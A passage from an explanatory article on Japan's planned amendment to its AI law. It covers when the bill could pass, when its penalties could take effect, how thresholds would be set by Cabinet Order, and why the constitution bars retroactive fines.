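To protect companies' trade secrets, the working group promised only to consider handling sensitive information carefully. This would be a weak safeguard without further protections, because a leaked description of how a model refuses to help with biological weapons could do more damage than a leak of ordinary business information.

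### When the bill could become law

Kyodo reported in November that the government would publish its overall plan for the reform by the end of the year. The council under Kihara is also due to produce an interim summary by then, but planned to leave the details of stronger AI governance until after the New Year. The government has said only that it wants to finish the bill early and submit it to the Diet. Faisal expects it to submit the bill in the ordinary session of 2027.

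An ordinary session usually opens in January and lasts 150 days, so it would end around June unless the Diet extended it. The government submitted the original AI bill on 28 February 2025, and the Diet passed it three months later. If the amendment followed the same timetable, it could become law by the end of May 2027. But it could take longer because, unlike the original bill, it would include penalties. The Cabinet Legislation Bureau will have to check that each offence is clear, and the LDP and both houses may want to know which companies are covered before they vote.

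The Act would probably not contain the exact thresholds even then. Japanese laws commonly leave numbers of users and technical standards to Cabinet Orders and guidelines, which officials write after the law has passed. They also tend to give companies time to prepare for new duties. For instance, the Diet passed an amendment adding penalties for foreign companies to the personal information law in June 2020, and it took full effect in April 2022. On a similar schedule, the AI penalties would start in 2029, although the government could well choose a shorter period given its concern about cyberattacks.

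Article 39 of the constitution forbids punishing people for something that was lawful when they did it, so the companies that did not cooperate with the government's earlier investigations could not be fined for that under the amended law. The government would have to ask them again, using a legal power that covered the question.
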